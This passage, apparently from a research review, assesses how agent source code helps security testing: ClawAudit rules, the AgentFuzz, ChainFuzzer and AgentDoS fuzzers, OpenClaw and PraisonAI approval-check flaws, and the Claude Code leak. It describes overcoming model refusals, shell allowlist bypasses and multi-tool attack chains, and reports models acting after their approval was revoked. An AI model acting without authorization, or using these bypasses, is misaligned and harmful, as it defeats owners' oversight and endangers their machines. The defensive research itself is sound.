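| Incomplete denylist (16) | 12.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50.0% |

### How much of the gain is real?

The rules seem to generalize beyond the advisories they came from. With ClawAudit's rules, Semgrep's recall was 65.5% on the earlier advisories and 66.8% on the later ones, and CodeQL's was 79.0% and 75.1%. Some individual rules were too narrow. For example, CodeQL's recall for command injection fell from 90% to 60%, though this is based on only 20 earlier and 10 later advisories. Both sets also come from the same project, where programmers tend to reuse names and habits. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested ClawAudit on another agent, so nobody knows how well rules that depend on names would transfer.

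The way Zhang and colleagues counted detections is a bigger problem. They counted an advisory as detected if the tool reported anything on any line of any production file that the fix changed. For example, if a file lacks a login check and a rule flags the same file for reading data without a size limit, the missing login check counts as detected. They chose this method because a fix often changes lines some distance from the faulty one, and they acknowledge that it can count too many detections. The existing rules benefited too, but a rule set that produces more reports will benefit more.

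On a full copy of OpenClaw, the existing CodeQL queries that finished produced 216 findings. CodeQL with ClawAudit produced 3,756, about 17 times as many, but its recall on the later advisories was only about five times as high.

Some detections could be due to chance. If 3,756 findings were spread at random across OpenClaw's 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files, about one file in five would have at least one. A fix that changed three files would then count as a detection about half the time, even if the rules had nothing to do with the flaw. This estimate is rough because real findings cluster in some files, and files that need security fixes probably contain more risky operations than most. The actual contribution of chance could therefore be higher or lower. Measuring it would require running the rules on similar files without known flaws, and the test set has none.

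The test may also have put the existing CodeQL queries at a disadvantage. For each advisory, the tools received only the OpenClaw files that the fix changed. A taint query needs the code for the whole path, so CodeQL could not find the connection if the untrusted data entered through another file. ClawAudit's queries mostly look for a missing check inside one function and don't need the other files.

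When CodeQL ran on the full copy of OpenClaw, 21 of its 104 existing queries failed to finish within four hours each, including the ones for command injection and forged requests. ClawAudit's queries took seconds to minutes. That speed difference is a practical reason to prefer simple rules, at least for this program and time limit. But the recall of 13.8% probably understates what taint tracking could find with a complete program and enough time.

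Some of the gain is still likely to be real. For instance, the rule for links to forbidden files looks for a specific missing check, and Semgrep had no equivalent rule. Recall for this type rose from 0 to 13 of 15 advisories. But the overall figure, which rose to 66.8% or 75.1%, measures how often the rules pointed to a file that needed fixing. The share of flaws they correctly identified is lower by an unknown amount.

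### Why 12% can't be multiplied by the total

An auditor using ClawAudit on the current code would start from its findings without knowing which files need fixing. On a copy of OpenClaw from June 5, 2026, ClawAudit gave 3,473 findings in production code with Semgrep and 3,756 with CodeQL. Zhang and colleagues report 12% precision, based on a check of 25 findings from each tool, in which 3 of each 25 were real.

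Taking 12% of 3,756, which is about 450, would not reliably estimate the number of undiscovered flaws in OpenClaw, because the researchers stratified the sample by rule. They drew findings from different rules separately, to cover more kinds of rule than a purely random draw would. A rule that fired a few times could have as much influence on the 12% as a rule that fired hundreds of times.

Suppose a narrow rule gives 10 findings, 5 of them real, and a broad rule gives 990, none of them real. An auditor who checks 10 findings from each rule will find 5 real flaws among 20, or 25%. Applying that rate to all 1,000 findings would give an estimate of 250 real flaws, when there are only 5. To estimate the total correctly, the auditor has to multiply each rule's share of real findings by that rule's number of findings, then add the results.

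ClawAudit's results look somewhat like this example. The six real findings each came from a different narrow rule, such as one for login code that lets people in by default. The rules with the most findings, which cover joining file paths, writing files and reading data without a size limit, had no real findings in the sample. The share of all findings that are real is therefore probably below 12%. But the sample included very few findings from any one rule, so a broad rule could still have found some real flaws among its hundreds of reports. Even a simple random sample with 3 real findings out of 25 would be compatible with a true share from about 3% to 31%.

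A single reviewer counted a finding as "real" if the code matched the weakness that the rule describes. The reviewer didn't have to show that an attacker could exploit it.

Many rules raise false alarms because they guess from a variable's name whether an attacker controls it, and names such as "input" and "target" are also common for values that the program itself supplies. Other false alarms occur because programmers often put a safety check in a separate file that the rule doesn't analyze. A red team could save a lot of time by starting with the narrow rules and using the broad ones only alongside other evidence, roughly as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

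### When faulty code looks correct

More precise tracing still wouldn't catch some flaws, such as the incomplete denylist for OpenClaw's settings, because recognizing them requires knowing what the program is supposed to allow. A rule can check that a list exists and that the program uses it, but not whether an entry is missing.

Missing ownership checks are also hard for static analysis to find. A function might receive the ID of a workspace, confirm that the caller has logged in and open the workspace. The same code is correct if every user may open every workspace, but seriously flawed if each workspace belongs to one person. If the program normally uses a function with a name like "checkOwner", a rule can look for places where the call is missing, but often no such function exists.

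Leaks of secret information are hard to detect for a related reason. A tool can recognize a line that writes to a log, but it can't always determine whether the text being written is secret. Secrets can also escape in error messages, web addresses and replies, so no single pattern covers every route.

The figures for incomplete denylists are a useful check on ClawAudit's recall. Zhang and colleagues explain that the faulty code in these cases looks just like correct code, yet CodeQL with ClawAudit "detected" half of the 16 advisories. Some of those may have contained a visible clue, but in others the rules probably reported something unrelated in the same file.

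One possible remedy is to infer the intended policy from the rest of the program. If nearly every function that opens a workspace first checks who owns it, a tool could report the few that don't. Zhang and colleagues propose this and suggest using earlier fixes in the same way, but they haven't built such a tool. The approach would work best where most of the code is already right. A tool that inferred the policy from OpenClaw's Telegram code, where matching by username was expected behavior, could have accepted that mistake as the policy.

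## How do fuzzers use an agent's code to reach a flaw through a prompt?

Static analysis gives an auditor a list of suspicious lines of code, but doesn't prove that an outsider can reach any of them. Fuzzers for agents start from a similar list and try to write an ordinary request that makes the running agent execute each line. They use the agent's code to choose the line, work out what to ask for, measure how close each attempt came, and detect success. AgentFuzz, the first of these tools, confirmed 34 flaws in 20 agents with no false alarms, though it probably missed more than its published recall implies.

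### Directed fuzzing

A basic fuzzer makes random changes to sample inputs, called *seeds*, and runs the program on each result. If an input makes the program take a new path, the fuzzer keeps it as a seed for further changes. This gradually covers more of the program, but the fuzzer spends most of its effort on code that nobody has reason to suspect.

A *directed* fuzzer concentrates on lines the tester has chosen. *Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Pham and colleagues, 2017) introduced a fast one called AFLGo. Before the run, AFLGo calculates how many steps separate each block of code from the target lines. During the run, it averages these distances over the blocks an input reached, and makes more variations of inputs with low averages. It increases this preference gradually, because the closest input may be at a dead end while a more distant one could lead to the target.

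Böhme and colleagues' main example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that let outsiders read private data from a server's memory. The change that introduced it added about 500 lines to a library of nearly half a million. When they aimed AFLGo at the changed lines, it exposed the flaw in under 20 minutes on average. Katch, an older tool that calculates inputs by logically analyzing the path to the target code, failed to expose it in 24 hours. Böhme and colleagues also suggest using directed fuzzers to check alarms from static analysis, which is close to what AgentFuzz does.

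AFLGo's method doesn't carry over directly to agents. It tries several thousand inputs per second, but an agent has to wait for a model's reply to each one. Randomly changing characters would turn most requests into gibberish. Progress is also harder to measure because, as *VeriGrey* points out, reaching new branches of an agent's code is poor evidence of new behavior.

Fuzzers for agents therefore use a language model to write and revise the inputs. This can help with ordinary software too. HGFuzzer, the tool in *Directed Greybox Fuzzing via Large Language Model* (2025), triggered 17 of 20 known flaws, while AFLGo triggered 5.

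### How AgentFuzz works

Liu and colleagues designed AgentFuzz to find flaws in which text from a chat message reaches a dangerous operation, called a sink. Its sinks are functions that run commands, execute code, fetch web addresses, fill in templates or query databases. AgentFuzz uses CodeQL to find every place where the agent calls one of these functions, then follows the callers backwards and collects the names of the functions and classes along the way.

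Tracing calls back from a flaw often ends at a tool, where the call graph has no link to the prompt. AgentFuzz doesn't need this link, because it sends the agent a request that should lead the model to choose that tool.

A language model reads the names in the code, infers what a component is for, and writes a request that matches that purpose. For example, if a code path runs from a component called "calculator" to a function that evaluates text, the model writes a request for some arithmetic. AgentFuzz generates one starting request for each path.

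It then runs the agent, records which functions were active and scores the request:

score = 0.5 × meaning + 0.5 × closeness − penalty

"Meaning" is a language model's 0-to-10 rating of how well the active functions match the ones that lead to the sink. "Closeness" is 1 divided by the number of steps left to the sink, or 0 if the call graph shows no route. The penalty grows each time AgentFuzz selects the same request or trail, so that it tries others. Meaning dominates the score because it can reach 10, while a request one step from the sink gets a closeness of only 1.

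AgentFuzz revises the best-scoring request in one of two ways. If the agent used the wrong tool, a language model rewords the request to suit the right one. If the agent used the right tool but an unmet condition in the code stopped execution from going further, AgentFuzz calculates a value that would satisfy the condition, then finds and changes the part of the request that became the tool's argument.

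A monitor attached to the sinks checks whether a harmless test value from the request reaches them. AgentFuzz reports a flaw only if it does, which largely explains the lack of false alarms. The monitor also detects flaws when the agent's reply looks normal.

### What an outside tester would have to guess

The search-tool flaw described earlier shows how much of this information an outsider lacks. The agent had a plain document search and a web search as well as the flawed document search.

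An outside tester would first have to suspect that a second document search existed. They would then have to write a single message that led the model to use that search instead of the plain one, with search text that contained the marker that triggered the flaw and was laid out in the way the code expected. The marker was an internal label that ordinary users have no reason to type.

Testers without the code would also learn little from partial success. A tester who had found the right tool but not the marker would probably see only search results, much like a tester who had found neither. AgentFuzz can distinguish the two cases because it records which tool ran, and the code shows which condition failed.

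The same example shows why AgentFuzz needs a score for meaning. A request that triggers the plain document search is nearly right, while one that triggers the web search is further off. The call graph has no route from either search to the sink, so both requests have a closeness of zero, and a measurement like AFLGo's could not rank one above the other.

### Results on 20 agents

Liu and colleagues tested AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents with web interfaces. It found 828 sinks in them and spent up to five minutes on each sink. The run took 69 CPU hours, and model fees were at most $6.90 per agent.

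It confirmed 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the agents. The paper lists 13 that allowed code execution, 10 that allowed forged requests, 5 that allowed command injection, 4 that affected database queries and 2 that involved templates. It gives an average "time-to-exposure" of about 122 minutes. This is the total running time divided by the number of flaws, so an auditor wouldn't normally wait two hours for a particular flaw to appear.

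The abstract gives the number of CVEs as 23, but one passage gives 27. The figure of 23 is better supported, because the detailed list has 23 CVE numbers and 11 flaws that have not yet been assigned one.

The researchers then tested on their own copies whether an attacker could do real damage, and report that all 34 flaws were exploitable. In 20 cases, the model's caution did not prevent the attack. Some developers had still relied on that caution, including those of TaskWeaver, a Microsoft agent framework that instructed its model to reject requests that seemed risky. The paper recommends replacing dangerous functions with narrower ones where possible, such as a function that can only do arithmetic, and isolating or checking the input to the rest.

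Liu and colleagues ran LLMSmith, the backward-searching static tool, on the same agents. It found 10 of the 34 flaws and raised 332 false alarms. Its precision was 2.9%, far worse than in its original test, where most of the reported paths were exploitable. That test covered frameworks, where the question was whether an app developer's call could lead to code execution. In a finished agent, text from a chat message must also reach that call and get past any checks on the way.

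The gap between AgentFuzz's 34 flaws and LLMSmith's 10 overstates the benefit of running the agent. LLMSmith searches for only three dangerous functions, and Liu and colleagues attribute 16 of its misses to this short list. Another 9 misses came from broken links in the call graph. If we count only flaws involving those three functions, AgentFuzz leads by 18 or 19 to 10. With a longer list, LLMSmith would have found more flaws but also raised more false alarms.

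Unlike static analysis, fuzzing requires someone to get each agent running and attach the monitors. This is partly why AgentFuzz did poorly in the TaintP2X comparison.

### Which uses of the code matter most?

Liu and colleagues also disabled parts of AgentFuzz one at a time:

| Version of AgentFuzz | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Complete | 34 |
| Selects requests by closeness, ignoring meaning | 27 |
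| Selects requests at random | 26 |
| Sends the starting requests without revising them | 25 |
| Starts from generic requests | 19 |

Replacing the code-derived starting requests with generic ones from existing security scanners and LLMSmith caused the largest drop. AgentFuzz could still reword the generic requests, but it often ran out of time before reaching the sink.

The version with generic requests found 19 flaws rather than 34, but it still used the code to locate the sinks, score each attempt, calculate missing values and monitor the result. A tester with no code would lose all of these as well. The paper doesn't test that case, so the comparison doesn't measure the full effect of having the code.

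The version that never revised its requests still found 25 flaws, nearly three quarters of the total, so for most flaws it was enough to read the names in the code and ask for the right tool. The search-tool flaw, with its hidden condition, shows why revision is useful, but it isn't typical.

Selecting requests by closeness alone found only one more flaw than selecting them at random, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Closeness, the measure that makes AFLGo work, therefore helps little here by itself, probably because the call graph is missing so many routes.

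### How many flaws did AgentFuzz miss?

The paper gives AgentFuzz's recall as 97%, or 34 out of 35 flaws. It describes the 35 as all the flaws AgentFuzz and LLMSmith found between them. But AgentFuzz's 34 include all 10 of LLMSmith's, so the 35th must have come from somewhere else. The researchers probably found it by hand when they checked for misses.

The researchers read the code around a random sample of 83 sinks that AgentFuzz had not reported. They judged that a user couldn't control 78 of them and that strict checks protected another 4. The remaining one was a real flaw, in which the agent stored text from one message and passed it to a dangerous function during the next. AgentFuzz missed it because the tool looks for flaws that a single message can trigger.

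This sample gives a more useful estimate of recall than the 97%. If each of the 34 flaws corresponds to one sink, AgentFuzz left 794 sinks unreported. The sample had one miss in 83 (1.2%), and at that rate there would be about 10 misses among the 794. Recall would then be 34 out of 44, or 77%.

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single miss. The true number of missed flaws could plausibly be from 1 to about 50, which puts recall between roughly 40% and 97%. The published figure is at the top of that range. The range covers only the kinds of sinks on AgentFuzz's list and assumes the reviewers judged all 83 correctly.

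### Flaws that involve several tools

An agent can reach some dangerous operations only after using other tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let a stranger's web page supply code that runs on the user's machine.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for sequences of tool calls that can reach a flaw. It reads the source code of an agent's tools and marks those whose input can affect a dangerous operation. It then works backwards to find tools that could supply this input. One tool can feed another directly, as when a search returns an address that a download tool accepts, or indirectly, as when one tool writes a file that another later reads. A language model discards sequences that no realistic task would need.

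It is hard to make an agent follow a particular sequence because the model may skip a step or choose another tool. ChainFuzzer compares what the agent did with the intended sequence and repairs the request. For example, if a later step needs a file that doesn't exist yet, ChainFuzzer adds an instruction to create it first. It accepts a request once it has worked five times in a row. In a sample of 200 sequences, the agent completed the intended one in 27% of runs with the first version of the request and 95% with the repaired version.

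Wu and colleagues tested ChainFuzzer on 20 popular open-source agents and frameworks, including OpenClaw, with 998 tools in total. ChainFuzzer marked 199 tools as dangerous, built 2,388 candidate sequences and found reliable requests for 2,213 of them. It reported 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 projects, and 302 of those flaws needed more than one tool.

Wu and colleagues report no disclosures, CVEs or replies from developers, so it is unknown how many of the 365 flaws that ChainFuzzer found have been confirmed by developers. They describe the flaws as confirmed and reproducible, meaning that ChainFuzzer's own monitors detected the expected effect. The flaws that AgentFuzz found have outside support, with 23 CVE numbers assigned.

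Some of the 365 cases may be intended behavior. In 225 of them the test input came from the user, and 82 of these were command injections. ChainFuzzer counts a command injection whenever the test input influences what reaches a function that runs commands. But many agents are meant to run commands for their users, and a user who runs the agent on their own computer could have typed the same command themselves. On a shared server, the same behavior could let one customer take over a machine that serves everyone. Whether a case is a flaw therefore depends on who is supposed to be able to run commands on the machine.

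The other 140 cases more plausibly count as flaws, because the test input came from outside content such as a web page or a stored file. They include 53 forged requests, 39 command injections and 26 cases of code execution. In some of these cases, the tester inserted the input directly into a tool's result, so a real attacker would still need a way to put it there.

The total also depends on how one counts. ChainFuzzer's 365 flaws end in at most 199 dangerous tools, so many must share a tool, and a single fix could remove several. AgentFuzz counts separate sinks, so its total of 34 isn't comparable to ChainFuzzer's 365.

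Wu and colleagues conclude that testing tools one at a time would miss most of the risk, since 83% of the flaws needed several tools. This applies to testers who send requests and watch for damage. An auditor who reads the code could notice each flaw's dangerous operation from one tool alone, because every sequence ends in a tool that passes its input to such an operation. The sequence adds evidence that an outsider's text can reach the operation, which helps in deciding what to fix first. The paper's experiment with sequence-building switched off found 63 flaws, but these are the ones that needed only one tool, so the result doesn't show whether reading each tool's code separately would miss the rest.

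The suggested fixes are mostly in the code. A tool that runs commands could accept only a fixed command with checked arguments, and a tool that fetches pages could accept only approved sites. The scaffolding could also label data with its origin and block text from a web page from entering a command.

### Running out of memory or disk space

In a *denial-of-service* attack, someone makes a program unavailable, for example by filling its disk. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentDoS, a fuzzer for flaws that allow such attacks. Some of the team also worked on AgentFuzz.

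AgentDoS uses the code to learn how long an agent keeps its data, which determines how to test it. If the data disappears after each reply, a single request has to exhaust the memory or disk. If it lasts until the chat ends, AgentDoS sends a series of requests in one chat. If it stays indefinitely, AgentDoS can spread the requests over many chats. Without the code, these cases would be hard to tell apart, because a reply doesn't normally show whether the agent has deleted its files.

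AgentDoS scores each request partly by how much memory or disk space it used, and reports a flaw when the agent stops responding. In 20 open-source agents, it identified 2,025 potentially vulnerable operations and confirmed 36 flaws in 16 of the agents, using 119 CPU hours. By publication, 15 of the flaws had CVE numbers.

Operations that store data indefinitely were the most productive targets, so a red team with little time could start with them. They made up 173 of the 2,025 candidates but accounted for 14 of the 36 flaws. About 8% of them had a flaw, compared with about 1% of operations whose data disappears after each reply.

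AutoGPT, for example, used to let users download files without an effective limit. The project now caps each download at 100 MB and each task's folder at 1 GB, and deletes the folder when the task ends. Such limits can interfere with legitimate work, such as a literature review that needs hundreds of papers, so developers have to set them to suit the agent's purpose.

Luo and colleagues also ran AgentFuzz on the same operations, with the same test for success. It found 3 flaws and missed 35. In 30 of those it missed, AgentFuzz reached the operation but didn't use enough memory or disk space to cause a failure. In the other 5, it started a new chat for every request, so the data never built up. A fuzzer can demonstrate code injection just by reaching the right line, but for these flaws it also has to measure the harm.

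Starting requests derived from the agent's code mattered less for AgentDoS than for AgentFuzz. With generic requests, AgentDoS still found 31 of its 36 flaws. It had up to 20 minutes per operation, compared with five for AgentFuzz, so it had more time to recover from a poor start. Requests to download or store something may also be easier to find by chance than requests for an obscure tool.

AgentDoS's published recall of 95% has the same weakness as AgentFuzz's. Luo and colleagues read the code around 103 unreported operations and found 2 real flaws. If that rate held across the roughly 1,990 operations that AgentDoS didn't report, it would have missed about 39 flaws, slightly more than it found, and its recall would be just under 50%. But with only two misses in the sample, recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 90%.

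Whether an agent runs out of space also depends on the machine it runs on. The researchers gave each agent the minimum hardware its developers specify, or 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space if they specify none. A larger server would take longer to fill, and some of the 36 flaws might be impractical to exploit there.

All three fuzzers can detect a flaw only if it produces an event that a monitor can recognize, such as text arriving at a sink or an agent that stops responding. Authorization bypass, the most common type of flaw in OpenClaw's advisories, often produces no such event. When a stranger gets past the sender check by using an approved person's display name, the agent carries out the stranger's order as it would its owner's. To detect that, a fuzzer would need information about who is allowed to give orders.

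## What do testers learn by reading routing, filters and permission checks?

Flaws in permission checks often don't show in an agent's behavior, but they can be easy to see in the code. Someone reading a check can see which cases it covers, when it runs and whether anything besides the model enforces it. People reading the code have found checks that run after the action they should prevent, checks that interpret a command differently from the program that runs it, and rules that exist only as instructions to the model. The code doesn't show which settings an owner has chosen, and some agents leave their strictest checks off by default.

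### Checks that run at the wrong time

PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building agents, lets developers supply a function that approves or rejects each tool call. According to GitLab's *GHSA-h2w2-v7j6-xqm4* (2026), PraisonAI's JavaScript package called this function only after the tool had run, because the library it used to query the model also ran any tool the model requested. When the function rejected a call, PraisonAI returned "tool_rejected" even though the tool had already run. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and version 1.7.2 fixed it.

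A black-box tester who rejected a call and read that result would conclude that the approval step worked, unless they separately checked whether the tool had done anything. The source code shows the mistake in the order of two function calls. The advisory demonstrates it without a model, using a stand-in for the model library and a tool that adds one to a counter.

OpenClaw had a milder version of this fault. Its Telegram connection downloaded media and saved it to disk before checking whether the sender was allowed to message the agent, according to OSV's *GHSA-h656-5vcf-cm23* (2026). OpenClaw still turned the sender away, so the conversation looked normal. Version 2026.2.24 moved the check to the start. The next release fixed a similar fault in the handling of Signal reactions (OSV's *GHSA-792q-qw95-f446*). Version 2026.3.28 fixed the same media fault in the connection to Zalo, another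 chat service (OSV's *CVE-2026-33576*). A tester who knew about the Telegram mistake could look for the same order of operations in the code for every other connection, while a tester without the code would need an account on each service and a view of the server's disk.

A check can also run too early. Suwansathit and colleagues count eight OpenClaw path traversal advisories in which the code checked that a file was in the permitted folder before working out where the file's links led.

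A person's approval can go out of date in the same way. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 fixed advisories in which an approval didn't match what the agent did. Thirteen were in OpenClaw, and two each were in Claude Code and Cursor, another coding agent. In five of the 17, something changed after the approval. For example, someone could rewrite a script the owner had approved, and the agent would run the new version under the old approval. In the other 12, the approval never covered the action. Sometimes the approval screen had left out part of the command.

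The remedy for outdated approvals is to check again and act in a single step that nothing can interrupt. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes a related fix for agents that check something with one tool and act on it with another. A monitor replaces the two tools with a combined one, removing the gap between the calls.

### Checks that misread the command

OpenClaw can limit its agent to shell commands that match an allowlist. Between February 22 and 24, 2026, the project patched three ways to bypass this list. Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the same assumption that a program can determine what a command will do from its text.

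The premise fails because other programs interpret the text after the check. The shell rewrites a command before running it, for instance by joining lines, filling in variables and running any commands nested inside. The program that the shell starts then interprets its options by its own conventions. The result also depends on earlier commands and on the state of the machine, such as which program a name currently refers to. The gate tested in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (2026) keeps no information from one statement to the next, so it checks each statement without the values of variables that earlier statements set.

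Each of the three OpenClaw flaws came from a different gap between the text and its effect:

- **Joined lines.** The shell sometimes treats text on two lines as one continuous piece. OpenClaw's parser handled the line break differently and could overlook a nested command. The repaired parser doesn't try to interpret such commands and counts them as failing the analysis.
- **Bundled tools.** Some programs contain many small tools, including a shell, in a single file. If the owner chose "always allow" for a command that used the bundled shell, OpenClaw saved permission for the whole bundle, which then covered any command run through that shell. The repaired code looks for the command inside the bundle, and saves no permission when the bundle is used for anything other than its shell.
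- **Shortened options.** Many programs accept abbreviated option names. OpenClaw compared options with a list of forbidden ones by exact spelling, so an abbreviation could get through. The repaired code expands the abbreviation first, and refuses options that it doesn't recognize or that could mean more than one thing.

All three repairs make OpenClaw refuse input that it used to allow because it failed to interpret it. These improvements are lasting, but each one makes the checker account for only one more behavior of the shell or its programs. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counted 171 public advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 for ways around the approval of shell commands, 113 for OpenClaw and 58 for ten other agents.

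Li also tested how widespread the problem is in current products by giving thousands of commands to the unmodified permission checkers from eight coding agents. Li then ran the same commands in Bash, a common shell, inside an isolated container. Monitors recorded which files changed and which programs started. Li counted a violation whenever a checker approved a command whose effects broke the policy.

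The violations had 17 separate causes, 15 of them defects and two permissive default settings. All eight checkers approved some commands with forbidden effects even when they split the command into parts exactly as Bash did. On the 55 cases that isolate this problem, the best checker approved 9 and the worst 47. More accurate parsing would therefore not be enough, because a checker also has to know how each program handles its options. Li reported the defects to the vendors on November 22, 2026, and is withholding the details while they prepare fixes.

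Li then ran the complete agents with two models. Forbidden effects occurred in all 16 combinations of agent and model, including 14 in which Li had configured rules against them. Li asked for the test commands directly in these trials, so the results show that the flaws are reachable but not how often an attacker would succeed.

The failed attempts are useful for comparing levels of access. With one of the models, 12 of 46 attempts had no forbidden effect. In nine of these, the model never tried to run a command. In two, it changed the command in a way that happened to trigger a request for approval. A permission check stopped the original command in only one. An outsider who counted blocked attempts would have credited the permission checks with protection that came mostly from the model. Li could tell the difference by testing the checkers separately and recording which commands each agent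 tried to run.

### Rules that only the model enforces

Developers of ordinary software usually restrict a dangerous operation with code that accepts only approved inputs. Liu and colleagues, who built the AgentFuzz fuzzer, noticed that agent developers often ask the model to refuse dangerous requests instead, even where code could restrict the operation. TaskWeaver, for example, instructs the model to reject risky requests, which leaves the model to decide what counts as a risk in each case.

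Such instructions gave little protection. For 14 of the 34 flaws that AgentFuzz found, Liu and colleagues had to overcome the model's refusal before they could do real damage, and they succeeded every time with simple, public techniques. By contrast, they judged four dangerous operations in their sample to be secure because of strict checks in the code. In one agent, Bisheng, the check allowed only certain numeric values.

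This comparison is somewhat biased toward code, since the researchers attacked the 14 but only read the code for the four. They also escaped code-based restrictions in five cases, so putting a rule in code doesn't guarantee that it is strong. The Bisheng check is convincing because it accepts so little. A check that must allow a wide range of program code but block the harmful parts is much harder to get right.

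Better models will probably resist more attacks, but a model can apply a rule only to information it has. Santos-Grueiro tested this without an attacker by giving five models tasks whose instructions permitted a change only while the owner's approval and certain other conditions held. Partway through, the owner withdrew approval or one of the other conditions changed. When not told of this, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without authorization in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. When told, they did so in one run and zero runs, respectively.

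Letting the models look up the current status had mixed results. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 34 of 36 runs and made two unauthorized changes, while Sonnet did so in 12 runs and made 22 unauthorized changes. When the service receiving the change checked authorization itself, no model made unauthorized changes. That result follows from the design, because the service and the study's judge applied the same rule. The check was also fast, with Santos-Grueiro's monitor adding less than a millisecond on average in a separate timing test.

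A tester with the source code can list the rules in an agent's prompts and search for code that enforces each one. An outsider who extracts the prompt learns the same rules, but not which ones the code enforces.

A fix can also depend partly on the model. One OpenClaw session can send a message to another, and OpenClaw used to store that message as if the user had typed it. An attacker who influenced one session could therefore give orders to another in the user's name. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the fix, which records where each message came from. Code now keeps these messages from entering the agent's memory as the user's words, whatever the model does. But the fix also relies on a short note that marks the message as coming from another session, and the receiving model still decides whether to obey the message.

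### One blocked request compared with the whole rule

A tester working without the source code sees how an agent handled the requests they tried, but has to guess how it would handle others, and a reasonable guess can be wrong. For example, PraisonAI's Python package asked for approval before running a shell command, and ran the command only if the user agreed. But it stored the approval under the tool's name alone, according to GitLab's *GHSA-ffp3-3562-8cv3* (2026), so approving one harmless command approved every later shell command in that run.

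An outsider could find this flaw by approving one command and then trying a different one in the same session. If they tested each command in a fresh session, the check would always appear to work. Someone reading the code can see that the program looks up approvals by tool name, so approving any tool once allows it to run with any arguments. OpenClaw's saved approvals are now much narrower. According to its documentation page *Exec approvals*, "always allow" covers only the same command with the same arguments in the same folder.

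Testers can read the routing code to find out who can change a rule. OpenClaw's gateway had a list of six commands that it would relay to the user's machine. Two of them read and changed the approval policy, so anyone who could relay an ordinary command could also rewrite the rules for approving commands. The fix removed both commands from the list and added separate code to refuse them.

Suwansathit and colleagues show that an outsider could combine this flaw with two others in OpenClaw to take control of the machine, although each flaw alone was rated moderate or high severity. The other two could expose the gateway's login token, which would let the attacker use the relay to change the policy and then run any command. A tester who tried ordinary commands against the approval step would have had no reason to suspect this, because the approval step itself was working.

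Tests that score only the outcome can miss unauthorized actions. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service requests. In 13 runs, an agent made a change just after losing its approval. The official scorer gave all 13 full credit because it checks only the final state of the database.

### Settings that the code doesn't show

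The OpenClaw allowlist protects only owners who have turned it on. According to the November 2026 documentation, commands that run directly on the owner's machine need neither an allowlist match nor approval by default, while commands in a sandbox are off by default. Owners can choose different settings for each machine, agent and session. A red team could spend weeks studying the allowlist parser and then test an installation that never uses it. The documentation also describes approvals as a way to reduce accidents and states that they are "not a per-user auth boundary".

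Reading the settings without the code can be just as misleading. PraisonAI's web chat interface loaded the administrator's approval setting and then replaced it with automatic approval, according to GitLab's *GHSA-qwgj-rrpj-75xm* (2026). An administrator who required manual approval would have seen that setting in the configuration, while the agent ran shell commands without asking anyone. Testers therefore need to read both the code and the settings, and then do a trial run. OpenClaw has a command that displays the policy in effect, but its documentation still recommends running something to confirm the result.

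A tester who knows that a protection is switched on still can't assume that it helps much. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) identifies ten types of security mechanism in 40 coding agents and tests nine of them in six agents, using a single model for 2,500 runs. The effects on security and usefulness varied by mechanism, agent and task.

### Designs that depend less on the check

Isolation by the operating system limits what a command can reach, regardless of how the checker interpreted it. One of the agents in Li's study has a read-only sandbox. Li ran 116 harmful test commands inside it, and none made a lasting change to a file. But when a command matched an "allow" rule in the agent's permission settings, the agent ran it outside the sandbox, so a mistake by the checker also removed the protection that would have contained the damage. Li recommends that approving a command never loosen its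 isolation.

Isolation also depends on correct configuration code. OpenClaw used Docker, a container system, to confine its tools, but passed its settings to Docker without checking them, so anyone who could influence those settings could give the container access to sensitive parts of the machine. In effect, the only protection came from Docker's defaults. The fix added 691 lines of code, including a module that stops certain folders from being shared with the container, though its list of blocked folders may be incomplete.

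Another approach removes the second interpretation. Li's design, ShellPlan, turns a command into a structured plan, checks the plan, and runs exactly that plan without a shell. It accepts only a limited part of the shell's language and only known-safe options for each program, and sends everything else to a person. ShellPlan approved none of the 4,174 harmful commands in Li's tests. Li designed both the tests and the defense, so results on new attacks could be worse.

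ShellPlan also stops some legitimate work. With no person available to approve commands, ten models completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks under ShellPlan, compared with 93 without it. Smaller models accounted for most of the drop, and the six strongest completed all 36 of their standard programming tasks. But in recorded sessions from the OpenHands agent, ShellPlan approved none of the 108 steps that only read files, because every command began by changing folders, which ShellPlan doesn't support.

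ShellPlan's own code also needed careful review. Two rounds of line-by-line reading and fuzzing on earlier versions found 33 faults, 14 of which affected security. A third round, on the version used in the tests, found another gap in how ShellPlan protects project files.

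## What changed when Claude Code's source code leaked?

Two days after Claude Code's source code leaked, a security firm published a flaw in the tool's permission checks, along with its cause and a possible fix. But this doesn't show that the leak made the flaw possible to find. Outsiders had already found similar flaws by studying a compressed version of the program, and thousands more people started examining the code on the day it leaked.

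### What the leak added

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally included an internal debugging file in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code. People used the file to recover about 512,000 lines of the original TypeScript source in roughly 1,900 files. In a statement quoted in Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026), Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. The leak exposed Claude Code's scaffolding, but SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* reports that it didn't include model weights.

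Outsiders already had the program, because Claude Code runs on users' machines. Before each release, a tool merges the source files and shortens the names in them, so a function that checks whether a file is in the permitted folder may be named "ww". The debugging file was a *source map*, which links the compressed code to the original. *Inside Claude Code* compares it to a translation key. The source map gave readers the original names, the division into files and the programmers' comments.

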